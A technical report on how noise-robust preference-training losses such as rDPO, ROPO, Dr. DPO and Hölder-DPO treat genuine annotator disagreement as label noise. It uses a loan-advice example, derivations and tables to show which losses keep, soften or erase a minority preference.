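# When noise-robust preference losses treat genuine disagreement between annotators as error

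## Preference pairs, label noise and disagreement

Developers use human judgements to adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and labels one response as better. The prompt, responses and label form a preference pair, and training on many such pairs moves the model towards the kind of response that annotators label as better. Some labels are mistakes, so researchers have developed robust preference losses, which are training objectives meant to produce nearly the same model even when some labels are wrong. Many of these losses reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability during training. However, the model may assign just as low a probability to a label that reflects an unusual but considered preference as to one made by an accidental click.

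Take a user who asks whether to lend a brother a large sum of money. The short response advises lending only what the user can afford to lose and putting the terms in writing. The long response fills a page and covers what family members owe each other, the brother's likely circumstances and the tax on any interest. Ana marks the short response as better and Ben marks the long one. Several things could explain Ben's label:

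- He slipped. He meant to choose the short response and clicked the wrong button.
- He misread the instruction. The guideline asked which response would help a hurried reader more, and he took it to ask which was more complete.
- He has a different taste, and simply likes thorough answers.
- He has different values. He thinks that any decent answer to this question has to mention family duty, while Ana thinks an assistant has no business raising it.
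- He had no real opinion, and the form made him choose.

The training data usually don't record why annotators disagreed. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, list factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone among the things that annotators weigh differently when they compare responses. Disagreement has mixed causes in other labelling work too. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and traced some disagreements to uncertain meaning and others to annotators' biases and artefacts of the task.

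### The margin and the gradient weight

Most preference training starts from the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. The model uses one reward function for everybody, so it can represent a difference between Ana's and Ben's choices only as chance. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting a reward model to the pairs and then training the language model to earn high reward, aims at an average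 preference and so treats human variation as noise.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins with the usual RLHF goal: high reward without drifting far from a reference model π_ref, with a constant β that sets the price of drifting. The model π that solves this problem exactly gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is the margin. Write w for the response labelled better and l for the other:

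g = β log[π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)].

Relative to the reference model, the model in training favours the labelled response when g is positive and the other response when g is negative. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(g). Its derivative with respect to g is −σ(−g), so the pair's weight in the update is σ(−g). This weight is about 0.02 at g = 4, 0.5 at g = 0, and about 0.98 at g = −4. A label that contradicts the model at g = −4 therefore gets more than fifty times the weight of one that agrees with it at g = 4.

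Rafailov and colleagues intended this weighting, and their experiments suggested that it matters, since a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. If the labels are right, it makes sense to concentrate training on the pairs the model gets wrong. But a wrong label to which the model assigns a low probability gets close to the maximum weight, so a fairly small number of mistakes can change the model a lot. A robust loss is attractive because it limits this damage, in some designs by shrinking the weight again once g is negative enough.

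### What counts as a mislabel

An improbable label is one to which the model assigns low probability, whatever its cause. A dissenting label is one that goes against what the model or most annotators prefer, whether or not it is a mistake. A mislabel is a label that does not match what the annotator would prefer on careful reading, for example because they clicked the wrong button. A minority preference is a considered preference held by fewer than half of the relevant people. A contested pair is a preference pair on which careful annotators disagree.

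Under this definition, only the annotator who gave a label can decide whether it was a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a procedure for natural language inference. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

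For one of their items, this gave a different result from a majority vote. According to the text, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and annotators judged whether this fits with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the two contradict each other, because the text mentions cents and not dollars. Two of the three colleagues later found that reason acceptable, so a majority vote among them would have kept the label. The annotator who had written the reason rejected it and so withdrew the label (the text gives only a lower price, not an upper one).

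*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The utility of a response a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the trained model gives each response a single score. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who depend on it. Here z is family income. In other cases it might be the annotator's identity, the instruction the annotator was following (one part of a dataset may ask for helpfulness and another for harmlessness),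 or a passing lapse of judgement. Hidden context therefore overlaps with the other categories, and includes both Ben's misreading and his belief in family duty, because neither is an input to the model.

### Two hard cases

Suppose Ben misreads the guideline the same way every time and, over several hundred pairs, marks whichever response is more complete. His label is wrong wherever the correct reading would have changed his choice, but these errors look nothing like noise. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves, as a clue to why they disagree with others, and Ben would pass easily. His mistake also does more harm than random clicking would. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta showed that machine learning can tolerate quite unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks random, but that a learner picks up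 patterned disagreement just as it picks up the real patterns in the data.

Explaining the guideline to Ben and asking him again would settle his case. If he changes his labels, they were mislabels. If he says he understood it the first time and still finds the fuller answer more useful to a hurried reader, he has a preference. This works only if the guideline was definite enough to misread. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and any two annotators agreed on 74% of posts on average. The second group applied detailed criteria for hate speech, and agreement rose to 94%. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and agreement was 73%, no better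 than in the first group. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with thin instructions fall back on their own views. An instruction to pick the "more helpful" response is similarly thin, so it is hard to tell whether an annotator misread it or has a different idea of helpfulness.

Suppose instead that the long response about the loan gets a tax rule wrong, and only one of ten annotators, an accountant, notices. She picks the short response and the other nine pick the long one. By count, her label is a minority preference, but it is not a mislabel, because she would stand by it however many times she reread the responses. The other nine may have read just as carefully without knowing the rule, so strictly their labels are not mislabels either. Her expertise is hidden context. It differs from a taste for short answers because most of the nine would probably change their minds if she pointed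 out the error, while nobody stops liking long answers on learning that other people like short ones.

A minority label, then, is only the label that fewer annotators chose, and it may be right or wrong. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point in passing: a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should certainly not assert it half of the time. Expertise does not always settle who is right either. In *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), medical experts and crowd workers marked which relations a sentence expresses. The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not state them. The crowd read more literally, which suited the task better.

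A lone expert is also the kind of annotator whom quality control tends to remove. Aroyo and Welty wanted to preserve disagreement, but they labelled workers low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, which protects workers who happened to get a batch of unclear ones but would not protect an accountant who is regularly the only one to spot an error. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) raises the same problem for annotators whose lived experience bears on a task such as labelling aggression, because generic crowd platforms have few of them and a majority vote overrules them.

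### Noise or signal

People who label language data were debating whether disagreement is error long before chatbots were trained on preferences. The older practice assumed that each item had one correct label, measured quality by agreement between annotators, and settled remaining disagreements by majority vote. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) describe a widespread belief that an agreement score of 0.8 guarantees usable data. Aroyo and Welty rejected these assumptions, arguing that disagreement "is not noise but signal". Unclear sentences produce more disagreement than clear ones, so disagreement provides information about the sentence, and stricter guidelines can raise the agreement score without improving the labels. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a cautionary tale in which researchers intent on high agreement sorted television programmes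 by violence and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The better evidence against the noise view comes from asking more people, which should reveal a clear answer if disagreement is only carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected more ratings, varied how much context the raters saw, and found that disagreement very often persisted. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, suggested calling such differences "human label variation", partly because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She distinguished this variation from errors such as lapses of attention, and sorted the available methods into those that resolve it, by voting or by discarding low-agreement items, and those that train on it.

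Not every label deserves to be kept, because, as Kraus and Kroll point out, labelling always produces some noise, even in subjective tasks. They propose placing tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks like counting the occurrences of a name, where a differing answer is almost certainly wrong. At the other are tasks in which people have to draw on their own beliefs, where differing answers are what one wants to measure. Preference data are hard to place on this scale because one dataset can contain both kinds of question. "Which response gets the tax rule right?" is near the counting end and "Which response gives family duty its due?" is near the other, and the annotator in the loan example has to answer both with a single label.

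Röttger and colleagues make the more practical recommendation of deciding what the data are for before collecting them. A company that enforces one content policy has good reason to suppress its annotators' personal views, but a researcher who studies those views has good reason to invite them. Data collected without choosing between these purposes serve neither well.

Recent work has mostly moved towards reducing noise while retaining genuine disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025), for instance, presents a model of annotator competence that should do both, and notes that few others have tried. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement in language processing, but practice has been slower to change. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in which the assumption of a single ground truth still turns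 disagreement into technical noise. Xu and colleagues observe that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per pair or merge several annotators' judgements into one label. A robust loss applied to such a dataset therefore has no direct information about whether a pair was contested.

### Three forms of pluralism

Whether losing a minority preference matters depends on what the model is supposed to do with it. Pluralistic alignment aims for an AI system to represent or serve people with differing values, not only an average or a majority. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it.

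An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable (the Overton window), gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Asked about the loan, it would set out both the cautious view and the view from family duty. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a bad choice can create false balance. A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that the user or developer specifies, so Ben could get an answer that takes family duty seriously. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints to allow, and the model may fall back on stereotypes of the people who hold them. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of that population would recommend the loan, the model would recommend it in 30% of its answers. This is useful for simulating a survey but much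 less useful for tax advice, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

All three depend on which people are chosen. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this choice as a separate question, with a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup as the possible standards. Ben's view could be a minority preference in the whole population and the majority preference in a subgroup.

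The three forms also depend on the labels in different ways. Distributional pluralism requires training to preserve the proportions. Steerability doesn't require accurate proportions, but the model has to learn what the minority prefers and which people or values go with that preference. The Overton form requires the model to keep a minority answer only if it is reasonable, and one of the tests that Sorensen and colleagues suggest is a minimum level of support, which a very small minority might not meet. A loss that discounts improbable labels could therefore make a model unusable for one of these purposes but leave it usable for another.

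### The concern

The concern about robust losses depends on five premises, any of which could be false. (1) A substantial share of the dissenting labels in real preference data reflect considered preferences rather than mislabeling. (2) Robust losses reduce a label's influence according to its margin, or something closely related, and not according to why the annotator gave it. (3) Minority preferences produce margins about as negative as mislabels do, and nothing else in the data given to the loss distinguishes the two. (4) The reduction is large enough in practice to move the trained model further towards the majority than ordinary training would. (5) The majority's preference is the wrong target on at least some of the affected pairs. If only the fifth is false, robust losses do suppress minority preferences, but there is little reason to object. If the third is false, the remedy is fairly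 easy, since a better loss could use whatever does distinguish the two.

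## What each loss learns from a pair on which people are split

A single preference pair is enough to show how a loss affects a minority preference. Suppose 100 people carefully read the two responses about the loan, and 70 of them mark the short one as better. Nobody makes a mistake or misreads the guideline. The share p who prefer the short response is then 0.70. Suppose also that the model can give this pair any margin without changing its behaviour on other pairs.

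Write m for the margin in favour of the short response. Then g = m on the 70 labels for the short response and g = −m on the 30 labels for the long one, and s = σ(m) is the probability that the trained model gives to an annotator choosing the short response. Each label pushes the margin towards the response it favours, and its gradient weight w(g) measures how hard. The margin comes to rest where the two camps push equally hard:

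p · w(m) = (1 − p) · w(−m).

DPO's weight is σ(−g). At m = 0 every label has the same weight, so the 70 majority labels push m up more than the 30 minority labels push it down, and m rises. As it rises, the majority's labels lose weight and the minority's gain it, until the two pushes balance at s = 0.70. The same argument gives s = p for any p. For the other losses, the formulas and most of the weights come from their papers. The resting points are this report's own calculations from those formulas, except where a paper is credited.

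A model can keep a 70/30 split in s and still write the short response far more than 70% of the time. By the definition of the margin, the odds that the model writes the short response rather than the long one are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(m/β). If the reference model is equally likely to write either response and β = 0.1, a common setting, a 55/45 split makes the model about 7 times as likely to write the short response as the long one, and a 70/30 split makes it about 4,800 times as likely. The model's writing would match the votes only at β = 1. So at β = 0.1, DPO keeps a 30% minority in its scores, but the model almost never writes the response that minority prefers. A robust loss can therefore visibly change what the model writes mainly on pairs where the votes are closer to even.

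### Losses that keep the split or move it towards a tie

IPO, a variant of DPO from Azar and colleagues, uses a squared error, (g/β − 1/(2β))². Every label asks for a margin of one half in its own direction. With 70 labels asking for m = ½ and 30 asking for m = −½, the best compromise is the average, m = p − ½, or 0.20. The sigmoid of 0.20 is only 0.55, but the sigmoid is the wrong scale for an IPO margin, and adding one half to m gives back 0.70 exactly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, accordingly list the squared loss among those from which one can recover the preference probability. (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, print IPO's loss with a sigmoid around g/β. This is probably a slip, since at β = 0.1 the target is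 5 and a sigmoid never exceeds 1.)

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, smooths the labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to Eric Mitchell and write it as

−(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g),

where ε is the assumed contamination rate. Each label counts as 1 − ε of a vote for the response it favours and ε of a vote for the other one. The model therefore learns s = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and at ε = 0.2 a share of 0.70 becomes 0.62. This is odd as a remedy for flipped labels. Random flips already pull a share towards one half, and cDPO pulls it further in the same direction. Its effect on a minority is mild, however: the model ends up less sure of the majority's preference than the annotators' votes would justify.

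DPO-PRO also moves towards a tie, most strongly where people disagree. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate of the share for each pair, which could come from several annotators' votes. It then trains against the share near that estimate that gives the highest loss. If the model favours the short response, the method replaces p with p − √(ρp(1 − p)), and if the model favours the long one, with p + √(ρp(1 − p)), keeping the result between 0 and 1. The constant ρ sets how far the share may move. For a majority p, the resting point is s = p − √(ρp(1 − p)), or a tie if that falls below one half. With ρ = 0.1, chosen for illustration, 0.70 becomes 0.56 and 0.55 becomes a tie.

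Kim and colleagues count human subjectivity among the sources of noise, so they did not design DPO-PRO to protect minority preferences, but it does use the information that a pair is contested. That information is usually missing. With one yes-or-no label per pair, the estimated share is 0 or 1, the square root is zero, and the method becomes ordinary DPO, as Kim and colleagues point out.

### Losses that sharpen the split

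Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO is biased, and propose a correction that they call robust DPO, or rDPO. Write ℓ(g) for the DPO loss −log σ(g). The rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

If someone has flipped a fraction ε of the labels at random, the average of this loss over the flips equals the DPO loss on the original labels. On a single pair, the loss is lowest at s = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which undoes the flipping. A share of 0.70 becomes 1 at ε = 0.3 and 0.83 at ε = 0.2, since 20% random flips would have reduced a share of 0.83 to 0.70.

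This is right if the flips happened. If the 30 people meant what they marked, the model overstates the majority, and it treats a pair as unanimous whenever the minority is no larger than ε. When the minority is smaller than ε, the loss has no minimum. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, for example, it keeps falling as the margin grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 and mentions disagreement between annotators as part of the problem. Even ε = 0.05 would make the model treat a 95/5 split as unanimous.

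The sharpening comes from the extra weight rDPO gives to agreeing labels, not from ignoring dissenters. Under the weights that Chowdhury and colleagues derive, an agreeing label at g = 3 counts for 0.38 under rDPO at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.05 under DPO, so the majority's labels continue to push the margin up long after their effect under DPO would have become small. A dissenting label at g = −3 also counts for more under rDPO, 1.29 compared with 0.95.

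ROPO does reduce the weight of very improbable labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add a sigmoid term to the DPO loss:

4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(g) + α σ(−g)].

The weight is 4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−g) · (1 + ασ(g)). It peaks near g = 0 and falls as the label becomes more improbable, but it levels off at 4α/(1 + α)², which is about a quarter at the paper's main setting of α = 14. The DPO term keeps the model from becoming certain. If a share p of annotators prefer one response, the model settles on a probability s for that preference, where s − p = α(2p − 1)s(1 − s). At α = 14, s is 0.79 when p is 0.55, and 0.95 when p is 0.70.

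Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid term alone returns only the majority side. They suggest that DPO's "softer" solution could help avoid discrimination against minorities, which is one of their reasons for keeping some of it. In their experiments, a smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summarisation. They explain this by saying that summarisation is more objective and that a smaller α allows more diverse answers. A smaller α also keeps slightly more of the split, but even at α = 6, the lowest value they tried, 0.70 becomes 0.91.

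The full ROPO method also discards the labels with the highest losses (20% of all labels in the main experiments) and trains again on the rest. If the 100 labels on the loan pair were the whole dataset, it would discard 20 of the 30 labels for the long response, and training on the remaining labels, split 70 to 10, would give s = 0.99. If only 20 people had preferred the long response, it would discard all of their labels.

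### Losses that give any majority certainty

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals the same constant K at every margin g. The simplest smooth example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−g), which is ROPO's extra term on its own. If the model gives the short response probability s, the loss is 1 − s on each of the 70 labels for it and s on each of the 30 labels for the long one. If p is the share of labels for the short response, the average loss is p − (2p − 1)s. This is linear in s, so when p exceeds one half, raising s lowers the average loss. Minimizing it therefore pushes s to 1 whether p is 0.55 or 0.95.

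Under a symmetric loss, an agreeing label at margin m has the same weight as a dissenting label at −m. The majority has more labels, so it pushes harder wherever the loss is not flat. Nishimori and colleagues show more generally that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of the responses but not the probability behind it. Their method, SymPO, uses such losses, including a ramp loss that is flat for margins above 1 or below −1. With the ramp, the model can stop at any margin from 1 upwards, so it need not become certain, but the range of possible stopping points is the same whatever the size of the majority.

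Dr. DPO gives a similar result by a different route. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, write its loss as

−β′ log E[exp(log σ(g)/β′)],

where E is the average over the dataset. Minimising this amounts to maximising the average of σ(g)^(1/β′), and on the loan pair that average is p·s^(1/β′) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(1/β′). If β′ is 1 or less, the maximum is at s = 1 for any majority. Above 1, the log-odds of s are the log-odds of p multiplied by β′/(β′ − 1). (The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)].) So β′ = 2 turns 0.70 into 0.84, and very large values approach DPO. Wu and colleagues recommend 1 as the default, which is exactly where the split disappears. In training, though, the average usually runs over a small batch, and a batch of one gives back DPO, so the result for the whole dataset is a limit that small batches may not reach.

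Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with two labels, one of which someone has flipped. The labels have log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0, and with β′ = 0.1 the method gives them weights of about 2.0 and 0.0. A log-probability of −1.0 means that the model gives the label a 37% chance. If 37% of careful people prefer the long response, a label favoring it should have that same log-probability, and at this setting the method would give the label almost no weight.

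Dr. DPO (Wu and colleagues) and DPO-PRO (Kim and colleagues) are both derived from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against an unfavourable reweighting of the data. Only DPO-PRO does this, so the two methods move the split in opposite directions. Dr. DPO's objective uses the reweighting under which the labels are most probable, which favours pairs the model already fits. Sharpening the split towards the majority is common among the methods in use. *TPO* (October 2026) names rDPO and Dr. DPO as the methods that target preference noise, and both sharpen.

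### Hölder-DPO and its normalising term

Hölder-DPO comes from the classical theory of robust statistics. Fujisawa and colleagues describe DPO as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the model's distribution and the data's, and replace it with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. They settle on the density-power divergence, partly because it also yields an estimate of the contamination rate. The loss they implement, for each label, is

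−(1 + γ)σ(g)^γ + γσ(g)^(1+γ),

where γ sets how strongly the method discounts improbable labels, and they use γ = 2 throughout their main experiments.

Setting the derivative for the loan pair to zero gives [s/(1 − s)]^(2−γ) = p/(1 − p), so for γ below 2 the log-odds of s are the log-odds of p divided by 2 − γ. At γ = 1 the model keeps the split exactly. At γ = 1.5 it learns a probability of 0.84 from a share of 0.70, and as γ approaches 2 it approaches certainty. At γ = 2, the default setting for Hölder-DPO, the loss is −3σ(g)² + 2σ(g)³. Its values at g and −g always sum to −1, so the loss is symmetric and makes the model certain of the majority's choice, however small the majority.

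When γ is above 2, the point where the pushes balance is unstable, so the outcome depends on where training starts. With p = 0.70 and γ = 4, the model becomes certain of the short response if s starts above 0.40, and of the long one if s starts below it. DPO-style training usually starts from the reference model, where s = 0.5, so the model would still end up favoring the majority's response on an isolated pair.

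The density-power divergence itself is not to blame. Its second term, the normalising term, is a sum over every possible outcome. A pair has only two possible labels, so for the loan pair the exact objective is

−(1 + γ)[p·s^γ + (1 − p)(1 − s)^γ] + γ[s^(1+γ) + (1 − s)^(1+γ)].

The objective's derivative with respect to s is a positive number multiplied by s − p, so the objective falls until s = p and rises afterwards, for every positive γ. Fujisawa and colleagues consider the normalising term intractable in general and approximate it by an average over the labels in the dataset. On the loan pair, this multiplies the penalty on the popular response, s^(1+γ), by 0.70 and the penalty on the unpopular one, (1 − s)^(1+γ), by 0.30, when both should count in full. At γ = 2, that change alone moves the solution from s = p to certainty (s = 1).

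Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarse approximation among the limitations of their method, but report that the objective stays robust in practice. For a pair with two possible labels, the exact term would take almost no computation, since σ(−g) is just 1 − σ(g). The approximation also changes the result as γ approaches 0. The exact divergence turns into the one behind DPO, but the implemented loss halves the log-odds, so that a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.60.

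One of their experiments fits this calculation. They trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. The average reward was 0.90 at γ = 1, where the model should keep the split according to the calculation, and between 0.94 and 0.96 at γ = 2, 4, 6 and 8. Certainty was the correct thing to learn here because each pair had one right answer: an automatic sentiment classifier had ranked every pair, and they had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. They make a similar assumption in their theory, that σ(g)^γ averages close to zero over flipped labels when the model has learned the clean distribution. On a pair with a true 70/30 split and γ = 2, it averages 0.21.

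The table gives s, the probability that the model learns for the more popular response.

| Loss and setting | p = 0.55 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| IPO (σ of the margin; p = m + ½) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1 |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
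| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 (default) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 (default) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact density-power divergence, any γ > 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

### The redescending property

Fujisawa and colleagues argue that a robust loss should be redescending, meaning that a label's influence on the trained model falls to zero as the label becomes less probable. They measure influence by how fast the learned parameters change when a small fraction of flipped labels enters clean data. For DPO and its variants, a flipped label's contribution depends on its gradient weight. For Hölder-DPO, it depends on σ(g)^γ · σ(−g), which is DPO's weight, σ(−g), multiplied by a factor that approaches zero for improbable labels. At γ = 2 and a margin g of −3, this product is about 0.002, while DPO's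 weight is 0.95.

The weight of a label in the implemented loss is slightly different because the approximated normalising term also contributes to the gradient. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of γ(1 + γ) · σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)², which at γ = 2 is the same for g and −g. The weights in the next table are comparable only within a row, since the learning rate can compensate for their overall scale.

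| Loss and setting | g = −3 | g = 0 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before dividing by the dataset average | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2, influence term | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.043 |
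| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2, implemented loss | 0.012 | 0.375 | 0.012 |

The negative entry for cDPO means that a label the model already fits very well pulls the margin back.

Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that no earlier variant of DPO is redescending, including Dr. DPO, whose influence they find approaches a non-zero constant. This is hard to reconcile with the gradient that Wu and colleagues derive for Dr. DPO, in which a label's weight is σ(g)^(1/β′) · σ(−g) divided by the average of σ(g)^(1/β′) over the dataset. For one very improbable label among many ordinary ones, the numerator approaches zero while the average barely changes, so the label's influence should vanish. With β′ = ½, the numerator is identical to Hölder-DPO's influence term at γ = 2.

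A loss can have the redescending property and still keep the split. At γ = 1 the implemented Hölder-DPO loss is, apart from a constant, (1 − σ(g))², which is the Brier score, a standard measure for judging probability forecasts. Its weight falls to zero for improbable labels, but it still gives s = p because the weights of agreeing labels fall even faster, so the two sides can balance. Conversely, the unhinged loss, 1 − g, is symmetric and gives every label the same weight at every margin, yet the majority still drives the margin up without limit. On an isolated pair, then, whether the minority view is kept depends on the weight at −m relative to the weight at m, not on its absolute size.

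### Why full robustness to flips erases the split

Some of this loss of information is unavoidable if a method must be unaffected by random flips at an unknown rate. Suppose that training on a pair gives the same result for every flip rate η from zero up to, but not including, one half. If everyone prefers the short response and each label is flipped with probability η, the share for the short response becomes 1 − η. A flip rate of 5% produces a 95/5 split, and a flip rate of 45% produces a 55/45 split. By assumption, training gives the same result for both splits as for the unanimous pair.

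On a second pair, no labels are flipped and 45% of people really prefer the long response. Its labels have the same distribution as those of the unanimous pair with 45% flips, so a method that receives only the labels has to give the same answer for both pairs. It therefore gives the same answer for 95/5, 55/45 and every majority in between. This is true whatever the shape of the loss, and even if the method has no loss.

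Symmetric losses meet the condition exactly. With flips at rate η, the expected loss on a label is

(1 − η)ℓ(g) + ηℓ(−g) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(g) + ηK.

The flips shrink the clean loss by a positive factor and add a constant, and neither moves the minimum. Nishimori and colleagues use this to show that minimising the noisy loss picks the same reward function as minimising the clean one. They extend the result to uneven flips, which can arise when an annotator favours one model's output over another's regardless of quality. Swapping the order of two responses reverses the label, so shuffling the order at random makes the flips even. In their worked example, the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs, no labels flip on those pairs and half of them flip on the others. After shuffling, this is the same as flipping 10% of all labels.

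rDPO escapes the argument because somebody has to supply ε. With ε fixed, it still distinguishes a 55/45 split from a 70/30 one. The price is that the correction is only as good as ε, and Liang and colleagues note that rDPO is noise-tolerant only if ε equals the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the rate is known and tune it by cross-validation in practice. The labels on a single pair cannot supply it. If q is the true share, the observed one is p = q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η, which is one equation with two unknowns. A share of 0.70 fits a unanimous public with 30% flips, an 83/17 public with 20% flips, or a 70/30 public with none.

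(cDPO also passes the test at ε = ½, as Liang and colleagues observe. At that setting it learns a tie from every pair, so no amount of flipping can change its answer.)

Nishimori and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the charge that their losses throw information away. Training improves on the reference model if the learned rewards rank the responses correctly, even if they don't give exact probabilities. But this guarantee depends on the assumption that one response has the higher true reward exactly when more than half of the labels would favour it. That is sensible for a pair where one answer is right and some people click carelessly. For Ana and Ben, it means treating Ana's preference as correct before training starts, so the theorem guarantees an improvement by the majority's standard.

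### What training in practice changes

All of these solutions assume a free margin and unlimited training, and a defender of robust losses could say that real training never reaches them. Early stopping helps most. Under the sigmoid loss, the margin on an isolated pair moves at a speed proportional to 2p − 1, so a 95/5 pair starts out nine times as fast as a 55/45 pair. If training starts at s = 0.5 and stops when the 95/5 pair reaches 0.95, the 70/30 pair has reached 0.88 and the 55/45 pair 0.66. The model still exaggerates the majorities on the 70/30 and 55/45 pairs, but it keeps their order and some of the distance between them. A penalty on large margins has a similar effect, because the net gradient toward the majority is weaker on a closely contested pair, so the penalty stops its margin at a smaller value.

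Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes unlimited data, and their results suggest how far practice is from it. They trained a network to say which of two handwritten digits was larger, using 10,000 pairs for a hundred passes. With the sigmoid loss, accuracy fell from 91% with no flips to 69% with 40% flips. With the logistic loss, which DPO uses, it fell from 90% to 58%. They also fine-tuned a language model on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, in a single pass. At 40% flips, the win rate of the sigmoid-trained model had dropped from 85.8% to 82.1%, and that of the DPO model from 84.5% to 79.6%. The sigmoid loss reduced the harm from random flips in both experiments, but the results were well short of the invariance in the proof, under which the flip rate would make no difference. The loss may fall equally short of erasing minority preferences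 in practice, although experiments with random flips can't show that.

Xu and colleagues observed that public datasets usually have one label per pair, or one merged label. If the model could set every margin separately, DPO and the sigmoid loss would both learn that label as certain, whether it came from Ana or Ben. The model is affected by a split only because its shared parameters make it treat similar pairs alike, so p is the share of labels for short responses across all the pairs that look like the loan pair. Sharing parameters also limits the collapse when the model can't raise its margin on a closely contested pair without fitting other pairs worse.

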